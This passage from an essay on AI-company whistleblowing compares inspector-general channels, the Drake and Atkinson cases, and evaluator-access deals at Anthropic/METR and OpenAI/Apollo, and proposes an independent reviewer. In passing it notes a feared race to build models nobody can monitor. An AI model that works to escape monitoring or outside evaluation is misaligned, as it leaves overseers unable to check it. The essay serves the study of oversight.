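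A warning about an AI model can help competitors even without technical detail, because it may reveal which approach works. The Astra article is an example. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it confused but also said he feared an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Korbak and colleagues, who disagree with OpenAI about almost everything else in the case, wrote that the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits.

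An outside evaluator may also be easier to infiltrate than the company. A small non-profit that holds secrets from several AI companies would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and may not be able to afford the vetting described earlier. A company is therefore entitled to control which outsiders receive its secrets and how. But companies can also apply this argument to information that is merely embarrassing. For example, an employee could tell a regulator that managers ignored a failed test without revealing anything about how to build the model.

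Motives are hard to establish, so it is better to judge a disclosure by what it contains and who receives it. An employee who sends a training recipe to a competitor deserves dismissal and perhaps prosecution, whatever their reasons. Telling an attorney general about a safety failure, without including the recipe, should never count as a security breach. Most hard cases involve staff who must reveal a technical secret to explain the danger, and they need someone authorized to hear it.

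### A reporting channel that can handle secrets

American intelligence agencies use inspectors general for this purpose. An inspector general works inside an agency and can see its secrets, but is legally protected from interference by its managers. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can bring the inspector general an "urgent concern", and the information stays among people entitled to see it. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

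Official channels for reporting wrongdoing do not always protect the people who use them. In 2002 a group of former National Security Agency (NSA) staff and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about a wasteful surveillance programme. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the investigators, who largely agreed with the complaint. In 2007 FBI agents looking for the source of a newspaper story searched the homes of Drake and several of the complainants. Prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies in 2010, some of them for keeping classified documents, and dropped them all the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Drake had also spoken to a reporter. However, a former official in the inspector general's office has alleged that colleagues there revealed his identity to prosecutors.

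In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. On legal advice from the Justice Department, the acting Director of National Intelligence did not pass it to Congress by the seven-day deadline. The complaint became public weeks later, and Trump dismissed Atkinson in 2020. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 other inspectors general in one night. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

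An AI company could avoid some of these failures by using a reviewer whom its executives neither choose nor pay directly. Government vetting would make it safer to give the reviewer access to every compartment. An employee would report a concern from a phone or at an office outside the company's systems, and would describe the relevant documents without copying them. The reviewer would retrieve them using their own access, so the employee would leave no trail of unusual downloads and take nothing out of the company. A credible report would go to the board and a named government official by fixed deadlines, without passing through the chief executive.

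The company should also have to show the reviewer its evidence before it dismisses anyone who has recently used the channel or worked with outside evaluators. In October, such a reviewer could have said publicly whether OpenAI's evidence supported the dismissals without revealing any of it.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access because it could not make all its safety information public. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. METR had proposed that companies also allow private interviews with staff.

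METR's terms with Anthropic keep model architecture off limits because of the risk of leaks. The three OpenAI researchers were worried about architecture, so METR could not check a warning like theirs at Anthropic without an exception. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four assessors are narrower. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. One of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This guards against rumours, but employees may hold back statements they know OpenAI will be asked to confirm.

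The company would have to protect the reviewer as carefully as its research leads, who have similarly broad access. If only 12 people knew about a test, the reviewer also cannot hide that a complaint about it probably came from one of them. It would help to interview all the staff in each sensitive compartment privately once or twice a year, whether or not anyone has complained, so that meeting the reviewer does not identify someone as a complainant.
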